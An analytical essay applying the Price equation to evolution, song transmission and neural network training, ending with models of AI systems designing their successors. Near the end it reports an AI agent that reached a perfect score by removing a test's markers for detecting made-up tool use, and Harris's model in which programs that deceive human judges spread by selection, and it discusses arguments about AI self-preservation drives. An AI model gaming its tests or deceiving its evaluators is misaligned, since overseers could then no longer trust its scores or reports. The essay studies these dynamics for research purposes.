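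In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why momentum matters less when each step uses little data. They trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens (words or parts of words) and tuned the settings separately for batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. At batch size 1, gradient descent without momentum performed about as well as Adam. They argue that small batches go with small steps, which don't overshoot.

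### The noise term

Frank adds ξ after deriving Mf and b from the two Price terms. Those terms already add up to the whole change, so an actual update leaves nothing for ξ to represent. Suppose the slope is 3 on all the data but 5 on a sample. With η = 0.1 and no momentum, the network moves by 0.5, and on the literal reading all of that is transmission. ξ is a separate 0.2 only if the other terms describe the expected step of 0.3.

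Grimmer objects on biological grounds that Frank adds the noise to complete the law and to aid exploration, without deriving it from genetic drift. Grimmer offers a derivation for asexual populations.

He follows a lineage whose traits form a bell curve with variance V. In one generation, selection moves its mean by V times the slope of log fitness, and mutation adds μ² to its variance in every direction. He then divides the lineage into smaller bell curves, each with variance V′, and follows one of them at random. The total variance is the variance within the parts plus the variance of their means, so the means have a variance of

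W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

where I is the identity matrix. Choosing a part at random moves the mean by a random amount ξ with this variance.

For a single trait, let V be 0.10 and μ² be 0.01. If V stays at 0.10, W is 0.01. If V falls to 0.05, W rises to 0.06. Since V also acts as the step size, a lineage needs extra noise when its steps are shrinking. In ordinary training, by contrast, halving the step size cuts the variance of the sampling noise to a quarter.

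The relation rests on several assumptions:

- An organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common other types are.
- Mutations follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same variance in every direction and every generation.
- Log fitness is approximately quadratic across the lineage, and V is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes. For larger V, the formula needs a correction for curvature.
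- The choice of V′ can't depend on the slope or curvature at the lineage's new position.
- V can grow by at most μ² per generation, because W can't be negative.

Grimmer is right that Frank's ξ has no derivation, but the noise in his own model doesn't come from the transmission term alone. Without mutation, W = V − V′, and all the noise comes from following some members and dropping others, which is chance in the selection term. If the lineage is always one individual with one child, V and V′ are zero, W = μ²I, and all the noise comes from mutation, which belongs in the transmission term.

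The noise also depends on how much of the population we track. If we tracked every lineage and weighted each by its accumulated fitness, the resulting total population would change without randomness. Grimmer treats the variation between samples of training data as a fitness function that changes from one generation to the next, as if each generation of birds hatched in a different habitat, so this variation enters through the force rather than through ξ.

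### An Adam without inertia

Adam's momentum doesn't fit Grimmer's account, because it can move a parameter when the current slope is zero. In his model only drift can do that. He therefore turns momentum into extra variance along the direction of past slopes, so that it amplifies the current slope but does nothing alone. Where Adam adds u times its rescaled running average, his version multiplies that term by

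d = mᵀDf/(mᵀDm)

where f is the current slope and D is Adam's rescaling. This number measures how far the current slope points along the running average. In the table, D is 0.1 for each of two parameters, u is 0.9, and the running average is (1, 0).

| Current slope | d | Adam's step | Modified step, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0.10, 0.01) | (0.10, 0.01) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0.09, 0.01) | (0, 0.01) |
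| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0.08, 0.01) | (−0.10, 0.01) |

The whole modified step now has the form Vf, so the momentum has moved from bias to force. With a single parameter, the change removes momentum because the modified step is D times the current slope.

The new version also calculates the rescaling only from earlier squared slopes, to satisfy the rule about V′, and adds noise with variance W. Grimmer tested it on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-parameter problem with a narrow curved ridge, and it climbed the ridge as noisy Adam did.

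He calls the change minor, but d had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 28 in this test, which suggests that the two algorithms often behaved differently. The steps weren't necessarily erratic, because d can be large just because the running average was close to zero. The test used one function with two parameters, so it is little evidence about neural networks.

### Added noise and sampling noise

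Langevin methods deliberately add noise to gradient steps. In the simplest version, each step is η times the slope plus a normally distributed random number with variance 2η. With η = 0.1 and a slope of 3, the slope contributes 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the steps are small, the parameter eventually visits each value roughly in proportion to e raised to its performance.

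Stochastic gradient descent gets its noise from minibatches, the small random samples of data that it uses to estimate the slope. The amount of noise depends on how much the slope varies between examples. If two examples both have the loss (θ − 5)², either one gives the exact slope and there is no noise. If their losses are (θ − 4)² and (θ − 6)², the average slope is the same, but at θ = 5 the first example moves the parameter down by 0.2 and the second moves it up by 0.2.

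Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) worked out this noise for networks whose layers only multiply their inputs, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. Such networks learn the features of a task one after another, starting with the strongest. The noise along each feature peaks before the network has fully learned that feature, then disappears unless the training labels contain errors. Minibatches slowed learning but didn't change the order. The proofs assume that the layers stay aligned and balanced, but the results held qualitatively in experiments without that assumption.

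Noise that is as likely to push a parameter up as down can still be stronger in some parts of the loss landscape than in others, and a network tends to leave the parts where the noise is strong. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this effect on functions of two parameters. They built each training loss by drawing 30 times, with replacement, from 30 candidate functions, so some candidates appeared more than once and others not at all. In the example they plot, this created a false minimum that was deeper and wider than the one that did well on all 30 candidates.

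Over 100 runs, minibatch descent had an average test loss of 5.33. Full-batch descent, which uses all the training data at every step, averaged about 11 or more, both with and without added Gaussian noise. Minibatch descent left the false minimum because the functions had different slopes there. Noise clearly helped the search escape in this case, but the kind of noise mattered, and the landscape had only two dimensions.

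### Full-batch training that matches minibatch training

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) asked whether a full-size network needs the noise. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The full-batch runs used all 50,000 pictures for every step.

| Training | Steps | Accuracy on new pictures |
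|---|---|---|
| Minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also a limit on the length of the slope vector | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty on smaller blocks of data | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer and more stable training recovered about eighteen of the twenty missing percentage points, and the penalty recovered most of the rest. The penalty is the sum of the squared lengths of the slopes for fixed blocks of the data. At θ = 5 in the example of two losses, it is zero when the examples agree and positive when they don't, so it pulls a network towards parameter values where different parts of the data agree.

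Earlier theory had predicted such a pull in minibatch training, because each step starts from where the previous minibatch left the parameters. When Geiping and colleagues added the same penalty to minibatch training, it made almost no difference (95.81%), as expected if minibatches already had much the same effect.

These full-batch runs still flipped and cropped the pictures at random. To remove this remaining randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every picture in advance. Full-batch training on this fixed collection reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for minibatches. Adding noise to full-batch training at the original settings gave 61.41% or 79.25%, depending on the kind of noise.

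So random exploration isn't necessary for good results on this task, and a force can do at least part of what the noise does. But the full-batch runs made ten times as many passes through the data. The penalty also uses the differences between blocks of data, the same information that shapes minibatch noise.

Noise in the parameters can act as a force too. In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026) added small random noise to a network's parameters before computing each slope. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes, equal noise in every direction gave most of the benefit of more elaborate schemes. On average, this method follows the slope of a smoothed loss, which penalizes sharp valleys. The noise changes the direction of the average step only because it is added before the slope is computed.

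*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which noise is useful only when the objective contains a penalty. If there is no penalty and only one best solution, using a tenth of the data per step just makes training ten times slower. With a penalty, the noise helps training leave sharp minima for flatter ones that work better on new data. In the picture experiments, by contrast, a penalty replaced the noise, so the two results don't combine into a general rule.

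### When every example is new

Language models are usually trained only once on most of their data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared this single-pass training with repeated passes over a smaller dataset, using two image classifiers and the language model GPT-2-small. With repeated data, small batches did worse at first but often ended with a lower loss on new data. With fresh data, larger batches did better after any given number of steps.

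Next, they tested whether noise had put the networks on a different training path. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped quickly, then followed the same curve as in a run that had used large batches from the start, but shifted in time.

The models' predictions also agreed. After a similar switch, a model differed from a large-batch model about as much as two large-batch models differed from each other. If the noise had led to a different kind of solution, the difference should have persisted after the switch. Vyas and colleagues conclude that in single-pass training, noisy steps follow roughly the same path as noiseless ones. They acknowledge that one can construct problems where this fails.

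Marek and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since every training algorithm they compared on their small language model did best at the smallest batch size. But they held the amount of data constant, whereas Vyas and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of steps. With 600 million tokens in sequences of 512, a batch size of 1 allows about 1.2 million steps and a batch size of 4,096 only about 286. Small batches can give better results in that comparison without any exploration, because they allow many more small steps.

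Srećković and colleagues varied the number of steps and the batch size separately, in models with at least 160 million parameters and no weight decay. With a fixed amount of data, stochastic gradient descent with momentum matched Adam at small batch sizes and fell behind at large ones. Allowing more steps narrowed the gap at large batch sizes too, so slow progress explained much of the apparent harm from large batches. In a model with a billion parameters, trained for 850,000 steps on batches of 16 sequences, stochastic gradient descent overtook Adam.

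## When transmission itself carries improvement

A gradient step and a rule that ignores the loss can move a parameter by the same amount. Suppose again that θ = 2 and the loss is (θ − 5)². With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent adds 0.6 to θ. A rule that always adds 0.6 has the same transmission term. To tell the two apart, we have to change the objective. If the best value were −1 instead of 5, gradient descent would subtract 0.6, while the other rule would still add it.

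A transmission term of zero doesn't rule out directed change either. If two networks at θ = 2 and θ = 8 move to 2.6 and 7.4, their average stays at 5, but the loss of each falls from 9 to 5.76.

Using performance as the trait doesn't solve the problem, because blind changes can also raise average performance. If performance is z² and every parent has z = 0, offspring at −1 and +1 all perform better than their parents, even though mutation favoured neither direction. Momentum, which uses information about performance, can also make performance worse once the slope has reversed. So we have to examine the mechanism to see whether the difference between descendants and ancestors depends on what would perform well.

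### Three ways for songs to get simpler

In culture, copying can produce a steady trend that looks like selection. Nettle simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. The trait was the entropy of a singer's songs, which measures how hard it is to predict the next note. Low-entropy songs are easier to learn because they repeat whole phrases and use fewer different intervals and note lengths.

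A singer's fitness is the number of learners who use that singer as a model. The transmission term is the average difference between a learner's songs and those of the learner's five models. Nettle compared three cases:

- **Selection alone.** Singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who copy them without any consistent error.
- **Biased copying alone.** Learners choose their models at random, but they forget some details and fill the gaps with something more predictable.
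- **Biased copying against selection.** Singers with complex songs have more prestige and attract more learners, but the learners simplify the songs by more than this preference raises their complexity.

Average entropy fell almost identically in all three. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Half the singers have an entropy of 4 and half have 6, so the average is 5.

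| Case | Share of influence held by the simpler singers | Average entropy of the models, weighted by influence | Average entropy of the learners | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 60% | 4.8 | 4.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Biased copying alone | 50% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Biased copying against selection | 40% | 5.2 | 4.8 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

A historian with recordings from each generation, but no record of who learned from whom, would see the same fall from 5 to 4.8 in all three cases. Recordings from more generations wouldn't help tell the cases apart, because the trend can continue in the same direction in each.

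### Design without selection

A song can become easier for people to sing because they forget the parts they find hard to remember. This can happen even if every singer has the same number of learners, so easy songs can seem well designed for human singers without selection, which is how biologists usually explain good design.

The simulations show only that this is possible, because Nettle built the biases into them. As evidence that real people have such biases, he cites transmission chain experiments. One participant hears a story or a tune and reproduces it, the next participant receives that version, and so on. Every version has exactly one descendant, so there is no selection between versions. According to Nettle, the versions still changed in consistent directions, and some chains developed regular grammar or rhythms common in music around the world.

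Another experiment isolated selection by having the public choose among computer-generated tunes, which became more like human music without any bias in copying. An experiment on disgusting stories measured both selection and transmission. Participants preferred to read the more disgusting stories and also made stories more disgusting when they retold them.

Nettle concludes that transmission may produce most of the design found in culture. The chain experiments support this only in part, because they deliberately exclude selection and so can't show how strong it is elsewhere. They do show that good design in a song or language isn't enough evidence of cultural selection.

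Nettle points out that if people change a practice in ways that help them survive, they may do so because genetic selection shaped their minds. That selection took place among their ancestors, so it isn't in the selection term for songs.

The result also depends on treating singers as the members of the population. If the members are phrases instead, part of the simplification counts as selection, because a singer who forgets a hard phrase and repeats an easy one gives the easy phrase two descendants and the hard one none.

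In some cases neither the selection term nor the transmission term is well defined. Nettle describes two researchers who develop a theory together. One suggests an idea, the other drafts a paper, and each then changes the other's mind. Each is both an ancestor and a descendant of the same theory, so we can't count how many descendants either one has.

### Learning that descendants inherit

Nettle uses the Price equation to restate the difference between Darwin and the earlier naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Lamarck thought that organisms changed to meet their needs and passed those changes on, which puts improvement in the transmission term. Darwin saw that good design could arise even if that term were zero.

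Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much inherited learning can speed up adaptation. In their model, everyone chooses between two actions each generation. Only one succeeds, and it is the same one for everyone. The trait is the probability of choosing the first action, and a line of descent grows fastest in the long run when this probability matches the first action's chance of success.

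That chance now rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has a trait value of 0.6, and the rest have 0.4. The table gives the average time the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it was losing.

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation | 22 |
| The same, plus one experiment per generation that closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

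We can work out the Price terms for the first generation with inherited learning. Nearly everyone moves from 0.40 to 0.42, so the transmission term is about 0.02. The selection term is at most 0.00001, because so few individuals start with the better trait value. If no one started with it, learning would still reach 0.6, but selection alone never could, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation.

Lo and Zhao assume that learning and experiments always move the trait towards a target, so the comparison doesn't show that directed change is faster in general. If the target is wrong, the same process produces the wrong behaviour, and running more experiments produces it sooner.

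Suppose the target is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The learners soon settle at 0.5, and the few individuals at 0.6 can then take over only through selection. We calculate that they would typically need about 450 generations to make up half the population, compared with about 115 if everyone else had stayed at 0.4. It takes longer because selection is weaker against the partly adapted learners.

Lo and Zhao give a real example of a wrong target. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. One descendant reached a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect made-up tool use.

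Building on successful ancestors may also add nothing. In some searches for scientific equations, a language model proposes formulas, a program scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as parents for the next round. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) compared this method with asking the same model for independent proposals, using the same number of calls. The proposals based on parents did no better. In these tests, good formulas seem to have come from what the model learned in training and from choosing well among its proposals, rather than from inheritance.

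### AI systems that design their successors

Harris replaces random mutation with design. In his model, each AI program proposes successors, and a transition kernel Q gives the probability that program m proposes program n. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. The possible programs form an infinite tree, in which no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

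Harris calls this process directed because it runs one way, but it need not tend to improve performance, since nothing in the kernel makes a successor better than its designer. Suppose each program has only one possible successor, and the fitnesses of successive programs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The population never contains more than one type, so the selection term is always zero. The transmission term for fitness is −1/2 in the first generation and −1/6 in the second, and fitness falls towards zero.

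Selection among several lines doesn't guarantee a rise either, because a program's current fitness may be a poor predictor of its successors' quality. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.1. A's line is larger at first, but B's overtakes it in the ninth generation. Harris therefore ranks programs by their lineage exponent, the long-run geometric mean of their descendants' average fitness.

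He then looks for conditions under which fitness must rise. Under "η-preservation", every program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This is too weak to guarantee a rise. If η is 0.01 and a program has a fitness of 2, the successors guaranteed to be at least as fit make up only 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times the original population. The same loss can recur in every generation.

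The stronger condition, "η-locking", requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. The program with a fitness of 2 then has the loss only once, after which its locked copies double in number every generation. Even if all its other successors fail, the locked copies outnumber a rival line with a constant fitness of 1 from the seventh generation.

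Harris proves that under η-locking, average fitness converges to the highest value that reachable programs attain or approach, provided that this value is finite. The locked copies never change, like the hypotheses in exact Bayesian updating, and selection shifts weight towards the best of them. The unlocked programs keep adding new candidates.

Locking preserves improvements but doesn't create them. If no line of design ever leads to a good program, the population converges to the highest reachable fitness, which is low. The proof also requires the same minimum η for every program, and each program's fitness must stay fixed. Exact copying is easy for software, but people would have to keep allocating computing power to old programs by the same standard. If they raised their standards as newer programs appeared, the locked copies would lose fitness and the theorem would no longer apply.

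Without an upper limit on fitness, a new program can be so successful that its descendants vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those descendants are useless. This can happen repeatedly, so much of the population may have low fitness at any given time. Harris also leaves out communication between programs, the merging of code from different lines, and programs that adapt their designs to their rivals.

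### When fitness rewards deception

Human judges might give more computing power to a program that only appears useful. Harris models this by making fitness the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving the judges. With η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values.

For example, suppose that two capable programs copy themselves exactly. The honest one has a fitness of 2, and the deceptive one gets an extra 0.5 for misleading its judges. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.25 each generation. If they start out equally common, the deceptive program is about 87 times as common after 20 generations. Neither program designs successors more deceptive than itself, so the increase is entirely due to selection.

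This result also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so every reachable level of one can occur with every reachable level of the other, and that their contributions to fitness add together. If deceptive programs had to give up 0.6 of their fitness from capability to gain 0.5 from deception, honest programs would win.

Harris suggests basing programs' reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the advantage of deceiving people. He grants that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

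The effect of a mistaken standard depends on which term of the Price equation it enters. In Lo and Zhao's model, it misdirects what individuals learn and pass on, but actual success still determines who reproduces, so selection can slowly correct the mistake. In Harris's model, the mistaken standard determines who reproduces, so selection makes the problem worse.

### The processes compared

The table compares the main processes covered so far. In the four rows about training, the population is a hypothetical set of several networks with different parameters, each trained separately, and the trait is a parameter. Exact Bayesian updating is the only process in the table that works entirely through the selection term.

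| Process | Moves the average | Adds variance | Enlarges the support | Uses information about performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Only if it is biased | Usually | Yes, when a variant is new | No |
| Recombination | Not for allele frequencies, but it can for combinations and for traits with interacting genes | Can raise or lower it | Yes, when a combination is new | No |
| Exact Bayesian updating | Yes, by selection | No, lowers it on average | Never | Yes, the likelihood |
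| Predict step of a filter | If the hidden quantity is expected to move | Usually | If the rule for movement allows new values | No |
| Gradient step | Yes, unless the steps cancel | Lowers it in a valley of the loss, raises it on a hilltop | Adds new values but abandons the old ones | Yes, the current slope |
| Weight decay | Yes, towards zero | No, lowers it | Adds new values but abandons the old ones | No, unless the objective includes it as a penalty |
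| Momentum | Yes, unless the steps cancel | Can raise or lower it | Adds new values but abandons the old ones | Yes, but it may be out of date |
| Minibatch noise | Not on average in a single step | Yes | Yes | Only through differences between examples |

In every case except Bayesian updating, the transmission term for the average corresponds only to the first column. The earlier checks for exploration cover the second and third columns, and the last column requires knowing the mechanism.

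The fair comparison for a gradient step is a complete cycle of mutation and selection, which can follow the same path on average. Mutation ignores performance, but selection then acts on its results. The table can therefore mislead if we compare a gradient step with mutation alone and conclude that evolution ignores performance.

### From evolution to trained networks

People often use evolution to predict how trained networks will behave. One common argument is that natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception, so training a network to score well might likewise produce one that pursues something other than a high score. Another argument, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, is that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute Hendrycks's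 argument in *The Selfish Machine?*.

Frank argues that because evolution and training share a mathematical structure, a result about one can explain the other. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) applies a result about networks to organisms. Large networks often generalize better to new cases than small ones. Because natural selection is a learning algorithm, he argues, more complex gene regulation should also make it easier for evolution to find general solutions.

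The shared equation can't support this inference by itself, because it also holds for a shopper who picks apples and bruises them, which gives no reason to expect generalization. Frank's argument has to rely on a more specific similarity between evolution and gradient learning, that both repeatedly adjust many parameters in the direction of better performance. This similarity makes his proposal plausible. The full-batch experiments on image recognition support it slightly, since they suggest that good generalization doesn't depend on minibatch noise, which evolution lacks. But training in those experiments used the slope directly, so his claim about gene regulation still needs evidence from biology.

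By contrast, *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats gradient descent within a training run as development, not as the population process that Price's equation analyses. In this account, selection acts on whole trained models, which people copy, modify, keep or abandon. Nettle similarly warns that an analogy between culture and genes leads researchers to look for selection and neglect what happens in transmission.

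The argument from contraception still holds against part of this objection. It requires only that a process reward what an organism or network does, regardless of its aims, and both natural selection and gradient descent do this. A network can therefore still pursue something other than its training objective.

The difference in transmission makes the analogy a weaker guide to how likely or how large such a mismatch would be. Most of what a person learns is not passed on through genes, whereas a network keeps the result of each training step in its parameters. Lo and Zhao therefore compare training to their inherited learning, not to selection among fixed behaviours. Retaining what it learns might keep a trained network closer to its objective than people are to maximizing their descendants. But that objective might be flawed, so the difference isn't reassuring in itself.

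Hendrycks's argument depends more on selection. It requires variants that differ in how often they are copied, and an ordinary training run has only one network. A drive for self-preservation could still develop during training, but only if it helped lower the loss or came along with something that did.

Selection among finished models is a better fit. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that natural selection works as well in computers as in living things and can produce selfish and aggressive creatures. But Boudry and Friederich argue that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent planning. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people breed animals for traits such as docility.

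In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry notes that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction. In their breeder scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

That is a good reason to doubt that selfishness is inevitable, but control over reproduction is control over fitness alone, not over how variants are produced. A dog breeder chooses which dogs mate, while blind mutation and recombination supply the differences between puppies. In Harris's model, people likewise choose which programs to run, but the programs design their own successors.
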